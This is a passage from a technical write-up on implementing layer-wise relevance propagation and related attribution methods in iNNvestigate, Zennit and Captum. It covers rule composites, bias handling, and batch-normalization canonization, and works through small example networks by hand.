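The last pair follows Alber's example for VGG-16, which uses the epsilon rule in fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in convolutional layers. The example network has no convolutions, so the rules can be assigned by layer position instead of layer type. With a negligible ε at the output layer and z+ at the hidden layer, the hidden relevances are (−1, 6, 0). Unit 1 then passes all of its −1 to x₁, and unit 2 passes 4 to x₁ and 2 to x₂.

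| Method | Registered mapping | Original class | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | Guided mapping at the ReLU | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Deep Taylor | z+ at both layers | (3.33, 1.67) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| LRP with two rules | Epsilon at the output, z+ at the hidden layer | (3, 2) | (0, 1) |

Only the two-rule version still distinguishes the classes after rescaling. Changing the output layer's rule from z+ to epsilon is enough to keep the negative weight that separates them.

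### The extra bias in the z+ listings

Alber's code listings of the z+ rule for convolutional and fully connected layers add a bias, `b`, that his formula lacks. The listings never define `b`, so running them causes an error.

Inserting the layer's bias for `b` would make the code run, but it would change the rule. A positive bias absorbs relevance. Worse, a negative bias can give the inputs more relevance than the unit has to distribute. Suppose unit 2 has a bias of −2, so that h₂ is 1 and the output is 1. The z+ rule gives unit 2 this whole output as relevance. Its positive contributions are 2 and 1, but the bias lowers the denominator from 3 to 1. The inputs would then receive (2, 1), three times the relevance available, instead of (0.67, 0.33).

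The released library appears to avoid this by adding only the positive part of the bias. In a bug report titled *Relevances not conserved in A1B0, W2, Bounded*, a user named Shreyas911 did the same and exactly reproduced the output of the library's rule for α = 1 and β = 0. The user objects that relevance is still not conserved when the bias is positive. In the user's test, the library's variant without the bias came closer to conserving relevance, but the remaining difference was larger than rounding error.

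However, including a bias in the denominator is a common convention. Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation*, which covers a set of attribution packages in the Julia language, also includes the bias in its general LRP rule. A correct z+ mapping can therefore either omit the bias and conserve relevance, or add the bias's positive part and treat the missing relevance as the bias's share. An implementation's documentation should state which it does.

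### PatternNet and PatternAttribution: mappings with fitted parameters

The mappings described so far use only the network's weights and activations. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods by Kindermans and colleagues, also need a pattern for each neuron, estimated from the training data. A pattern is the direction in which the neuron's inputs vary with the signal it detects.

A neuron's weights can differ from its pattern because the weights also have to cancel noise. Suppose the training inputs have the form s · (1, 0) + n · (1, 1), where s is the signal and n is independent noise. Unit 1 of the example network has weights (1, −1), so it computes x₁ − x₂ and recovers s exactly. The x₂ term only subtracts the noise, so the unit's pattern is (1, 0).

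PatternNet replaces the weights with the patterns in the backward pass to estimate the signal in the input. PatternAttribution instead uses the product of each weight and the corresponding entry of the pattern. Alber describes it as a form of Deep Taylor that searches for the root point along the pattern. For unit 1, the products are 1 and 0, so x₁ receives all the relevance. Deep Taylor's formula divides such products by their sum, but PatternAttribution does not, so it conserves relevance at a neuron only if the products sum to 1. A program can check this after fitting.

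The interface handles PatternNet and PatternAttribution without any change to its four arguments. The analyzer object stores the patterns, and its mapping looks up the one for the current layer. PatternAttribution inherits PatternNet's code and changes only the function that supplies the parameters. The user must call `fit` with training data before the first analysis, unless ready-made patterns are available. Alber and colleagues report that fitting the patterns on ImageNet took less than an hour on one GPU.

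Alber's listing keeps the patterns in a list and removes the last one at each layer. This works only if the backend visits the layers in exactly the reverse of the list's order. A network with parallel branches can have several valid topological orders, so two layers of the same shape could receive each other's patterns without an error. Storing the patterns in a dictionary keyed by layer avoids this.

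### DeepLIFT: a mapping with a second forward pass

DeepLIFT is a harder test of the interface because it explains the difference between the outputs for an input and a reference input. At a ReLU, it replaces the derivative with (h − h′) / (z − z′), where primes mark values for the reference. At a linear layer, it uses the weights as usual, and at the end it multiplies each score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

With the reference (0, 0), every z′ and h′ in the example network is zero, so the ratio becomes h/z and DeepLIFT gives (2, 3), the same as LRP-0. The reference (0, 1) has z′ = (−1, 1, 1) and an output of 3. The actual input (2, 1) has z = (1, 3, −3), so the ratio at unit 3 is (0 − 1) / (−3 − 1) = 1/4. The ratios at units 1 and 2 are 1/2 and 1. The attribution is (2, 0), which sums to 2, the difference between the outputs 5 and 3. x₂ is attributed zero because it has the same value in both inputs. Unit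 3 is inactive for the actual input but still affects the calculation because it is active for the reference.

A DeepLIFT mapping therefore needs the reference values z′ and h′, but its arguments contain only the activations for the actual input. A developer can run the network on the reference first and pass the stored activations through the extra state, or process the input and the reference as one batch so that the layer's input and output arrays contain both. Either way, the backend has to prepare a second forward pass, which a local mapping cannot do.

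According to iNNvestigate's changelog, version 1.0.6 added a beta version of DeepLIFT based on the work of Ancona and colleagues, and a wrapper for the separate DeepLIFT package. Version 2.0.0 removed DeepLIFT without a stated reason.

### The 2019 benchmark

Alber compared the speed of iNNvestigate with that of the LRP Toolbox, an earlier program based on the Caffe framework. He timed Deconvnet, LRP with the epsilon rule, and LRP with different rules for different layers on VGG-16, averaging over ten runs of 512 images each. The computer had 24 processor cores and an Nvidia P100 graphics card.

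iNNvestigate was up to 29 times as fast as the Toolbox when both ran on the CPU, and up to 510 times as fast when iNNvestigate ran on the GPU and the Toolbox stayed on the CPU. The larger figure reflects differences in both software and hardware, so it does not measure how much the common backend improves speed. iNNvestigate took up to three times as long to set up because it first had to compile a computational graph, but its faster processing made up for the delay after a few images. These figures come from 2019 software and hardware, so they are a poor guide to the speed of current implementations.

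### The present condition of the library

iNNvestigate is still available, but its development has largely stopped. Version 2.0.0 moved it to TensorFlow 2 and "temporarily" removed PatternNet and PatternAttribution, along with the versions of LRP-0 and the epsilon rule that ignore biases. The project description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *innvestigate* page, part of an index of scientific software, still marks PatternNet as unavailable. It gives TensorFlow 2.6 to 2.14 as the supported range and requires users to switch off eager execution, TensorFlow 2's normal mode of running operations immediately.

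The index lists 61 open issues and no commits in the most recent year it counted. Ecosyste.ms dates the repository's last update to April 2025. SignXAI2 still uses a modified version of iNNvestigate for TensorFlow models, and it uses Zennit for PyTorch models.

For version 2.0.0, the developers added tests to ensure that its attributions were identical to those of version 1.0.9. Anyone who moves the code to another framework can do the same, but such tests also preserve any errors in the old version. A new implementation therefore also needs tests on small networks with attributions worked out by hand, including at least one network with a branch and one with both positive and negative biases.

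## Zennit: assigning a rule to each layer

Zennit is a library that runs LRP, Guided Backprop and related methods on PyTorch networks. Unlike iNNvestigate, which has its own code for visiting the layers in reverse order, Zennit uses PyTorch's automatic differentiation and replaces the gradient only at selected layers. A table called a composite assigns a rule to each layer. In a 2023 preprint, Zennit's developers, Anders and colleagues, called this assignment the biggest challenge in implementing rule-based methods.

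### How a hook replaces the gradient

PyTorch networks consist of modules, objects that each represent a layer or a group of layers. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls at a set point in the forward or backward pass. In their paper of January 2026, Anders and colleagues describe how Zennit uses hooks at each layer that has a rule:

1. Before the layer runs, a hook sends its input through an identity function. The input doesn't change, but PyTorch's record of the computation gains a node in front of the layer.
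2. After the layer runs, another hook prepares to catch the gradient that will arrive at the layer's output.
3. During the backward pass, this gradient arrives and Zennit stores it.
4. PyTorch computes the gradient at the layer's input as usual.
5. A hook at the identity node replaces that gradient with the result of the rule, and PyTorch carries the result on to the earlier layers.

Suppose the hidden layer of the example network uses the z+ rule, and the relevances (−1, 6, 0) arrive at its output. PyTorch multiplies them by the layer's weights and gets (5, 7). The hook then replaces this with (3, 2), the result of the z+ rule.

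The identity node matters when several layers share an input. A hook on the shared input would receive the sum of all their gradients and could not replace only one of them. With a separate node for each layer, PyTorch adds up the replaced values just as it adds up gradients. PyTorch also adds up everything that arrives at a layer's output before the hook stores it, which is the order Guided Backprop requires.

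A new rule needs only one function. According to Zennit's *Writing Custom Rules*, this function receives the module, the ordinary gradient at its input and the values that arrived at its output, and returns the replacement. For LRP, the library offers a template that follows the method's four-step procedure. LRP-0 then looks like this:

```python
lrp_0 = BasicHook(
    input_modifiers=[lambda x: x],
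    param_modifiers=[lambda w, name: w],
    output_modifiers=[lambda z: z],
    gradient_mapper=lambda R, z: [R / z[0]],
    reducer=lambda x, c: x[0] * c[0],
)
```

With no arguments, the template applies the epsilon rule, and its default ε takes the sign of the denominator. The built-in z+ rule runs two modified copies of the layer so that it also handles negative inputs correctly.

Until the user removes the hooks, every gradient calculation on the network returns relevance instead of the gradient. Zennit can remove them automatically at the end of a code block. This substitution can also be useful. For example, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, so it becomes a smoothed version of LRP while a composite is active.

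The user also chooses the starting value. The example in Zennit's project description starts with 1 at the chosen class and 0 elsewhere, so the attribution sums to 1 instead of the class score. This changes only the scale if the score is positive, but reverses every sign if the score is negative. The second class of the example network, −2h₁ + h₂ + h₃, has a score of −0.5 at the input (2, 0.5). LRP-0 gives (−2, 1.5) when it starts from the score but (4, −3) when it starts from 1, so x₁ appears to support a class that it counts against. Passing the score as the starting value avoids this.

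### What a composite contains

For each module in the network, a composite returns either a rule or nothing. It can match modules by type, name or position. According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, the first matching entry applies, entries for names take precedence over entries for types, and entries that a user adds to a built-in composite take precedence over its own. A special list for the first layer applies only to the first module that matches it.

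The following table shows three built-in composites, with the default parameters from the reference pages of Zennit.

| Layer | EpsilonPlus | EpsilonGammaBox | GuidedBackprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First linear layer | Same as others of its type | Box rule, with bounds from the user | Derivative |
| Other convolutions | z+ | Gamma, γ = 0.25 | Derivative |
| Other dense layers | Epsilon, ε = 10⁻⁶ | Epsilon, ε = 10⁻⁶ | Derivative |
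| ReLU | Pass | Pass | Guided mapping |
| Other activation functions | Pass | Pass | Derivative |
| Average pooling, explicit sums | Norm | Norm | Derivative |
| Max pooling | Derivative | Derivative | Derivative |

Dense layers are fully connected layers. The Pass rule leaves relevance unchanged, and the Norm rule divides it in proportion to the input values. If an average pooling layer receives the activations 1 and 3 and a relevance of 4, its derivative assigns 2 to each input, while Norm assigns 1 and 3. Both conserve relevance, so a conservation check would not reveal a missing Norm rule. Max pooling and operations that only rearrange values, such as concatenation and slicing, need no rule.

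Matching by type has no effect on the example network, where both layers are dense. EpsilonPlus assigns the epsilon rule to both and returns (2, 3), the same as Gradient × Input. A user who wants different rules must assign them by name:

```python
composite = NameMapComposite([
    (["hidden"], ZPlus()),
    (["output"], Epsilon()),
])
```

With a negligible ε, this gives (3, 2). The four possible combinations of LRP-0 and z+ are:

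| Output layer | Hidden layer | Original class | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | LRP-0 | (2, 3) | (−2, 3) |
| LRP-0 | z+ | (3, 2) | (0, 1) |
| z+ | LRP-0 | (3.33, 1.67) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| z+ | z+ | (3.33, 1.67) | (0.67, 0.33) |

The two classes stay distinct after rescaling only if the output layer uses LRP-0. If it uses z+, unit 1 receives no relevance, and the hidden layer's rule no longer matters. If it uses LRP-0, unit 1 receives negative relevance, and the hidden layer's rule determines how much of it reaches each input.

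### Evidence from trained networks

LRP users had adopted composites because their heatmaps looked better. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues were the first to measure the benefit, in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019). They tested CaffeNet on about 10,000 PASCAL VOC photographs and VGG-16 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For each image, they calculated the share of positive relevance inside a box drawn around the object. A weighted version multiplies this share by the ratio of image area to box area, which gives small objects more influence.

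| Rules | CaffeNet, weighted | VGG-16, weighted | VGG-16, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon in dense layers, α = 2, β = 1 in convolutions, flat rule in the first layer | 2.716 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Epsilon in dense layers, z+ in convolutions | 2.664 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 2.128 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| z+ everywhere | 1.486 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.943 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
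| Equal scores for all pixels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

The flat rule in the first row divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs.

Both composites beat the uniform rules on the weighted measure. On the unweighted measure for VGG-16, however, the combination of epsilon and z+ scored lower than both z+ everywhere and Guided Backprop. The combination's advantage comes from small objects. When an object's box covered at most a quarter of the image, the combination placed 34.7 percent of the positive relevance inside the box, compared with 30.6 percent for z+ everywhere and 31.2 percent for Guided Backprop.

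The two uniform rules, LRP-0 and z+, ranked in the opposite order in the two tests. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's low score on VGG-16 to the network's greater depth, which makes gradients noisier. They attribute z+'s low score on PASCAL VOC to its tendency to mark all the objects in photographs that contain several classes. Since the tests differed in both network and dataset, the results cannot separate these two causes.

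The measure also assumes that the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by replacing either the object or its surroundings with average colors. The class score fell more when they replaced the object. But the assumption holds only on average, and a correct map would score badly for the PASCAL VOC classifier that recognized horses by a watermark.

A more direct test is whether the map changes with the class. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu et al., 2022) used Zennit to compare each map with the map for another class chosen at random. A higher score means the map depends less on the class. On VGG-16, z+ in every layer scored 1.00 and EpsilonPlus scored 0.57. On ResNet-18, the scores were 0.97 and 0.70, even though the two settings differ in only one dense layer.

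The other quality measures hardly reflected this change. On VGG-16, a perturbation test gave 0.35 for z+ everywhere and 0.36 for EpsilonPlus. The share of top-ranked pixels inside the object's box was 0.70 for z+ and 0.69 for EpsilonPlus. An image with one main object is therefore a weak test of whether a map is specific to the class, and an implementer who tests only localization could miss the most important effect of a composite.

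Pahde and colleagues also searched for the best γ values on VGG-13, a network with ten convolutional layers. They divided the layers into four groups: the first three convolutions, the next four, the last three, and the dense layers. They tried six values of γ between 0 and 10 for each group, which gives 1,296 combinations. They ran each combination on both the original network and a canonized version, for 2,592 runs in total.

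Different groups of layers affected different measures. The value of γ in the first three convolutions largely determined how much the map changed when the input changed slightly, while the other groups had no effect on this. The dense layers had the most influence on whether the map changed with the class, as the output layer does in the example network. High values of γ in the first convolutions improved faithfulness, localization and conciseness, apparently because they reduced noise. But the best combination was different for each of these three measures, so a user has to decide which one matters most before tuning the rules.

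Pahde and colleagues plotted the score for each value of γ in one group, averaged over all settings of the other groups. Such averages can hide interactions between groups. In the example network, the hidden layer's rule matters only when the output layer uses LRP-0, but averaging over both output rules would make its effect look weak with either one. The search also covered only one network and one family of rules, so its best values may not transfer to other architectures.

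### First in the code, but perhaps not in the network

Zennit cannot inspect the graph of layers when it assigns rules, because PyTorch records the graph only during the forward pass. Zennit's *Writing Custom Composites* explains that a composite visits modules in the order the network's code created them. The "first layer" is therefore the first one the programmer defined, even if the data reaches it last.

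Suppose EpsilonGammaBox assigns the box rule with bounds of −3 and 3 to the first dense layer of the example network. If the code defines the hidden layer first, the result is (2.62, 2.38). If it defines the output layer first, that layer gets the box rule, and the result is (4.71, 0.29). Both results sum to 5, and the network makes the same predictions either way.

Zennit's documentation is also inconsistent about which layers can receive the box rule. The guide to composites includes dense layers, but the reference pages mention only the first convolutional layer. If the reference pages are correct, both layers of the example network would get the epsilon rule, and the attribution would be (2, 3), ranking x₂ first instead of x₁.

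EpsilonPlusFlat assigns the flat rule to the first linear layer, even if that layer is dense. In the example network, every hidden unit then divides its relevance equally between x₁ and x₂, so the two scores are equal for any input, and here they are (2.5, 2.5). Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that the flat rule is unsuitable for dense layers. It works for convolutions because each unit there takes input from only a small part of the image.

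Counting layers is also unreliable. The guide to custom composites contains two examples that assign rules by number. One counts only linear layers, and the other counts every module that contains no other modules, including ReLUs and pooling. In VGG-16, the first ten items include ten convolutions under the first method but only four under the second. The guide advises against numbering layers because such composites are usually written for one network, and a table of layer names is more transparent.

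### Layers that no rule reaches

As in iNNvestigate, a layer without a matching rule keeps PyTorch's ordinary gradient, and Zennit gives no warning. This happens when a name in the composite is misspelled or a custom layer belongs to none of the listed types. With LRP-0 at the output of the example network, an unmatched hidden layer again gives (5, 7) instead of (2, 3).

Zennit also cannot attach a rule to an operation that isn't a module. PyTorch offers ReLU both as a module and as a plain function, and many programmers use the function because it is shorter. When they do, the GuidedBackprop composite has no ReLU module to change, and it returns the ordinary gradient, (1, 3), instead of (2, 2). The plus sign that joins the branches of a skip connection has the same problem, so Zennit's canonizer for ResNet replaces it with a sum module.

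Calling ReLU as a function often doesn't change the LRP result, because its derivative is 1 for active units and inactive units have zero relevance under LRP-0 or z+. The same is not true of smoother activation functions. If SiLU replaces the ReLU in the example network, LRP-0 gives (2.16, 2.68) when SiLU is a module with the Pass rule. When SiLU is a plain function, PyTorch multiplies the hidden relevances by its derivative, and the result is (2.81, 2.75). The ranking of the features changes, and the relevances sum to 5.55 instead of the output, 4.84.

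A rule can lose its settings even when it is matched to the right layer. A composite copies the rule for each layer, and by default it creates the copy without arguments. One of Zennit's sample rules multiplies negative inputs by a factor that defaults to 0.2. If a user set the factor to 0.23 but did not write a copying function, every layer would use 0.2. Another sample rule stores the layer's input under a fixed name, so if the network used the same layer twice, the second input would overwrite the first.

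A user can check the assignment by printing the rule for each module before computing any attributions:

```python
seen = {}
for name, module in model.named_modules():
    print(name, composite.mapping(seen, name, module))
```

"None" means that the module keeps its gradient, which is correct for max pooling and for modules that only contain other modules. Plain functions do not appear in the list, so the user must compare the list with the code of the forward pass. For LRP, the user can also compare the total relevance before and after each layer. One of Zennit's developers posted code on GitHub that does this. This check would locate the unmatched hidden layer, but it would not detect a flat rule or a box rule in the wrong place.

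### Rule support in Captum

Captum, a general attribution library for PyTorch, also includes LRP. According to Captum's *LRP*, the decomposition uses rules "chosen for each layer". Captum has an epsilon rule, a gamma rule and a rule for α = 1 and β = 0. foxai, an explanation library built on Captum, imports the first two. In their 2026 comparison of attribution software, Anders and colleagues understate what Captum now offers, listing only the epsilon rule and no way of assigning rules to layers.

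Anders and colleagues also object that the recommended combinations of rules take substantial work to set up in Captum, whereas Zennit provides them as ready-made composites.

Rules with the same name can also differ between the two libraries. A user who applied Captum to a ResNet-50 reported on GitHub that Captum's rule for α = 1 and β = 0 removes negative weights instead of negative contributions. This changes the result when inputs are negative. For the input (2, −1), Zennit's z+ rule would give x₂ a third of hidden unit 1's relevance, while the formula in the bug report would give it none.

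## Batch normalization: one function, two decompositions, two attributions

The z+ rules in Captum and Zennit can give different attributions because the libraries define the rule differently. Even one rule in one library can give two attributions for the same prediction if two networks compute the same function with different layers. Alber illustrated his open question about decomposition with batch normalization, a layer that rescales the values inside a network. Without changing the prediction, a program can treat a convolution and the batch normalization after it as two components or merge them into one, and it can treat batch normalization itself as one linear layer or two.

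### Implementation invariance

An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives the same attribution for any two networks that compute the same function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) use this property as an axiom, together with a "dummy" axiom, which requires a score of zero for any input the function does not depend on.

The gradient has this property because it depends only on the function, and the chain rule gives the same derivatives however the network is split. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion use only gradients or outputs, so they are invariant too.

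LRP and similar methods don't guarantee the same explanation for two networks that compute the same function. Pahde and colleagues point out that these methods treat a prediction as messages passed between neurons, so their explanations depend on the network's structure by design. This can be reasonable if two networks reach the same outputs by detecting different features. It is harder to defend for batch normalization, where merging two layers only multiplies and adds constants. Software that prepares networks for deployment often merges these layers to save time, and a user would not expect that to change the explanation.

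### Two linear layers or one

The problem occurs even in a network without any ReLU. Let u₁ = x₁ − x₂, u₂ = x₁ + x₂ and y = u₁ + u₂. The x₂ terms cancel, so y = 2x₁. For the input (2, 1), u is (1, 3) and y is 4.

If a program merges the two layers, the weights are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the z+ rule gives (4, 0). With two separate layers, z+ first divides the 4 into 1 for u₁ and 3 for u₂. u₁ receives contributions of 2 and −1, so it passes its relevance of 1 to x₁. u₂ receives contributions of 2 and 1, so it passes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The total is (3, 1).

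x₂ now has a quarter of the relevance although it has no effect on the output. It reaches y along two paths, with weights of −1 and +1. The merged layer adds these weights before the rule sees them, whereas z+ in the two-layer form discards the negative path and keeps the positive one. The gamma rule with γ = 1 discards less and gives (3.33, 0.67) for two layers, compared with (4, 0) for one. All of these attributions sum to 4, so a conservation check would accept each of them.

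LRP-0 gives (4, 0) in both forms because, as in a ReLU network, it equals Gradient × Input, which is implementation invariant. The two are equal because unit k receives the relevance uₖwₖ, where wₖ is its weight to y, and LRP-0 then divides this by uₖ, which leaves wₖ.

The cancellation fails if uₖ is zero. For the input (1, 1), u is (0, 2) and y is 2. The merged layer gives the attribution (2, 0). In the two-layer form, LRP-0 divides zero by zero at u₁. A program that adds a small ε to the denominator passes no relevance back from u₁ and returns (1, 1). The epsilon rule is therefore close to invariant only when every intermediate sum is much larger than ε.

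Merging linear layers also works only when no nonlinearity separates them. If u₁ and u₂ each pass through a ReLU, the values at (2, 1) stay the same, z+ still gives (3, 1), and the output is still 2x₁ for all nearby inputs, but the ReLUs prevent the two layers from being merged.

Pahde and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Grégoire Montavon in which two implementations of the same function received very different relevance scores. They conclude that restructuring the network can overcome the problem. Restructuring can remove some differences between implementations, such as a separate normalization layer, but it does not make the rules themselves invariant to implementation.

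### Guided Backprop also depends on the implementation

Pahde and colleagues class Guided Backprop as implementation invariant, arguing that it relies only on the gradients of the whole function. But it also clips scores at each ReLU, and networks that compute the same function can have different ReLUs.

For example, every number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so the function f(x) = x can be written with or without ReLUs. Without them, Guided Backprop returns the derivative, 1. When the function is written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and x = −2, the first ReLU is inactive. The second is active, but its output has a weight of −1, so it receives a score of −1, which Guided Backprop sets to zero, making the attribution 0 instead of 1.

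The ordinary gradient is 1 in both forms because the two minus signs in the second path cancel. The exception is x = 0, where the ReLU has no derivative. Software usually substitutes 0 there, so the computed gradient of the second form is 0.

Pahde and colleagues left Guided Backprop out of their experiments on the grounds that merging batch normalization does not affect it. This is correct when the merged layers are both linear, because the ReLUs stay where they were and Guided Backprop uses ordinary derivatives everywhere else. It is not always correct when a ReLU is between the two layers.

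### What batch normalization computes

During training, batch normalization subtracts the mean of the current batch of examples from each value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. It then multiplies by a learned weight g and adds a learned shift t. In a convolutional network, all positions in a channel share these numbers. After training, the layer uses a stored mean m and a stored variance v instead of those of the current batch:

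BN(u) = s · (u − m) + t, with s = g / √(v + δ)

Here δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a trained network, all these numbers are fixed, so batch normalization is a linear function plus a constant. If an implementer computes an attribution without first switching the network to evaluation mode, the layer keeps using batch statistics, and the explanation of one image depends on the other images in the batch.

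Suppose a layer computes u = 2x₁ − x₂, and the batch normalization after it has m = 3, s = −2 and t = 2. The normalization computes −2(u − 3) + 2, which equals −2u + 8. For the input (2, 1), u is 3 and the output is 2. Merging the two layers gives −4x₁ + 2x₂ + 8, which is also 2 for this input.

A program can handle the normalization in at least five ways:

| Treatment of the normalization | z+ without biases | LRP-0 with biases in the denominators |
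|---|---|---|
| Merged with the layer before it | (0, 2) | (−8, 2) |
| Separate component, one linear layer | (0, 0) | (−8, 2) |
| Separate component, two linear layers | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Passed over, relevance unchanged | (2, 0) | (2.67, −0.67) |
| Ordinary derivative | (−4, 0) | (−5.33, 1.33) |

Under z+, merging the normalization gives all the relevance to x₂, and passing over it gives all the relevance to x₁. Both attributions sum to the output. Setting x₁ to zero raises the output from 2 to 10, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it to 0, so only x₂ supports the output. The normalization's negative scale reverses the effect of both inputs, and passing over the normalization ignores this reversal.

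As a separate component, the normalization has only one input, which contributes −6. The z+ rule passes nothing back because this contribution is not positive. LRP-0 passes back −6, which becomes (−8, 2) at the inputs, and assigns the remaining 8 to the bias.

The third row corresponds to Alber's second example. The program first computes (u − 3)/1, then multiplies by −2 and adds 2. The intermediate value is zero because u happens to equal the stored mean, so a program with a small ε passes on no relevance. Normalized values cluster around zero, so splitting the layer at this point carries a particular risk of small denominators.

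The last row shows the result when the software has no rule for batch normalization and uses the derivative instead. Doing so multiplies the relevance by −2, and neither attribution sums to the output.

### Merging formulas for three layer orders

Canonization means rewriting a network into a standard form that computes the same function before attributing it. For batch normalization, this means merging the layer into a neighboring linear layer. Let w be the weight from input j to output k of the linear layer, and b the bias of output k. Pahde and colleagues give formulas for three orders:

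- **Linear layer, then batch normalization.** VGG and ResNet use this order. The new weight is s · w and the new bias is s · (b − m) + t, with the normalization's values for output k.
- **Batch normalization, then linear layer.** The new weight is w · s, with the scale of input j. The new bias is b plus the sum of w · (t − s · m) over all inputs.
- **Batch normalization, ReLU, then linear layer.** DenseNet, an image classifier in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, uses this order. The program first swaps the normalization and the ReLU, and then applies the second formula.

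Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues had already derived the first two cases in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Their formula for batch normalization before a convolution gives one bias per channel, which is exact only if the convolution uses no padding.

Padding adds values, usually zeros, around the edge of an image so that the network can apply the filter there too. The original network adds these zeros after the normalization, so they do not receive its shift. The filter therefore covers fewer shifted values at the edge than in the middle, and the merged layer needs a bias that varies with position. Pahde and colleagues illustrate this with a normalization that adds 1 to every value and a 2-by-2 filter of ones. The correct bias is 1 in the corners, 2 along the edges and 4 in the interior. A program can find these values by filling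 an image with the constant t − s · m and running it through the original convolution, but it must recompute them when the image size changes.

Merging can also involve only part of a layer. Relation Networks, which answer questions about images, feed image features, coordinates and an encoded question into a fully connected layer. Only the image features have passed through batch normalization, so merging must change the weights applied to them and leave the other weights unchanged.

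### Swapping batch normalization and ReLU

The DenseNet order requires a new activation function because a ReLU after the normalization cuts off at a different point from a ReLU before it. The cutoff is where the normalization's output is zero, which happens at input z = m − t/s. The new function is max(x, z) if s is positive and min(x, z) if s is negative. A channel with s = 0 has no cutoff and needs separate treatment.

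For negative scales, the formula that Pahde and colleagues print wrongly keeps x if x < −z, when the correct condition is x < z. For the normalization −2u + 8, the cutoff z is 4. At u = 3, the original network computes ReLU(2) = 2. The correct formula keeps the 3, which the normalization turns into 2. Under the printed condition, 3 is replaced with 4 because it is not less than −4, and the normalization turns the 4 into 0. Comparing the network's outputs before and after canonization on a few inputs would reveal such an error, and also a wrong bias at the edges.

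Even a correct swap can assign relevance to an inactive unit. Suppose the next layer adds two units, h₁ = ReLU(2u − 8) and h₂ = 5. At u = 3, h₁ is inactive, so z+ assigns all the relevance, 5, to h₂. After the swap, the first unit's new activation function returns max(3, 4) = 4. With a merged weight of 2, this unit contributes 8, which a merged bias of −8 cancels. If h₂ needs no change, z+ without biases now divides the 5 between the two units in the ratio 8 to 5. The inactive unit receives 3.08, and a rule that passes relevance unchanged through activation functions carries it further back.

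The swap also affects Guided Backprop. In the original order, the method clips a score at the ReLU and then multiplies it by s. After the swap, it multiplies first. The results differ if s is negative, because multiplying by s flips the sign that determines whether the score is clipped. If the software recognizes only standard ReLUs, it may miss the new function and use its ordinary derivative instead.

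### Measured effects of canonization

Early work mainly compared heatmaps to find a better way to treat batch normalization. In *BatchNorm Decomposition for Deep Neural Network Interpretation*, Hui and Binder (2019) tested LRP on several classifiers and then proposed a rule for the normalization layer itself. Guillemot and colleagues instead merged normalization layers with adjacent layers and compared this with skipping the normalization layers. They used the z+ rule in the hidden layers and the box rule at the input.

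On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the network had seven convolutions, each followed by batch normalization. The merged version gave clearer contrast between object and background, especially when the background was not uniform. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network showed little difference between the two versions, apart from slightly lower relevance inside the loops of digits such as 0 and 9. Fully connected networks with batch normalization gave unusable maps in both versions, with relevance spread over the center of the image.

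Guillemot and colleagues judged these maps by eye and expected a good one to highlight what a person would. Guided Backprop's reconstructions show that a clear outline does not prove that a map describes the network's decision. The experiment shows that the treatment of batch normalization changes the map, but it is weak evidence that merging makes the map more accurate.

Motzkus, Weber and Lapuschkin (2022), in *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization*, were the first to report a measured benefit, on versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with batch normalization. Pahde and colleagues extended the tests to more architectures, using 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with up to 640 images per class. The table below gives some of their scores before and after canonization, on the same measures as their comparison of composites. Higher is better for faithfulness (the perturbation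 test, which blurs regions) and localization, and lower is better for the similarity between maps for different classes.

| Network | Rules | Faithfulness | Localization | Class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | EpsilonPlus | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | EpsilonPlus | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | EpsilonPlus | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
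| EfficientNet-B0 | α = 2, β = 1 in convolutions | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.72 → 0.65 | 0.57 → 0.51 |
| DenseNet-121 | EpsilonPlus | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |
| DenseNet-121 | α = 2, β = 1 in convolutions | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.44 |
| DenseNet-121 | z+ everywhere | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.58 → 0.72 | 0.75 → 0.89 |

DenseNet-121 gained most from canonization. Its maps had often concentrated on small groups of pixels, and the low faithfulness scores suggest that these pixels had little effect on the network's output. Canonization also made the maps less sensitive to small changes in the input. With EpsilonPlus, the sensitivity score fell from 0.63 to 0.19. These scores do not show whether relevance assigned to inactive units reduced the gain.

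On ResNet-18, by contrast, canonization hardly changed any of the three scores. On EfficientNet-B0, the result depended on the rules. Faithfulness rose slightly with EpsilonPlus but fell from 0.29 to 0.20 with α = 2, β = 1. With α = 2, β = 1, it also fell on PASCAL VOC, from 0.18 to 0.11. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this combination of rules does not suit EfficientNet. Before canonization, however, the combination scored slightly higher on faithfulness than EpsilonPlus, so the problem appeared only in the merged network.

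The DenseNet maps for different classes also became more similar. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to better localization, since maps that all concentrate on the same object resemble each other. But the maps could also be more similar because they lost information about the class, which the localization and blurring tests hardly detect.

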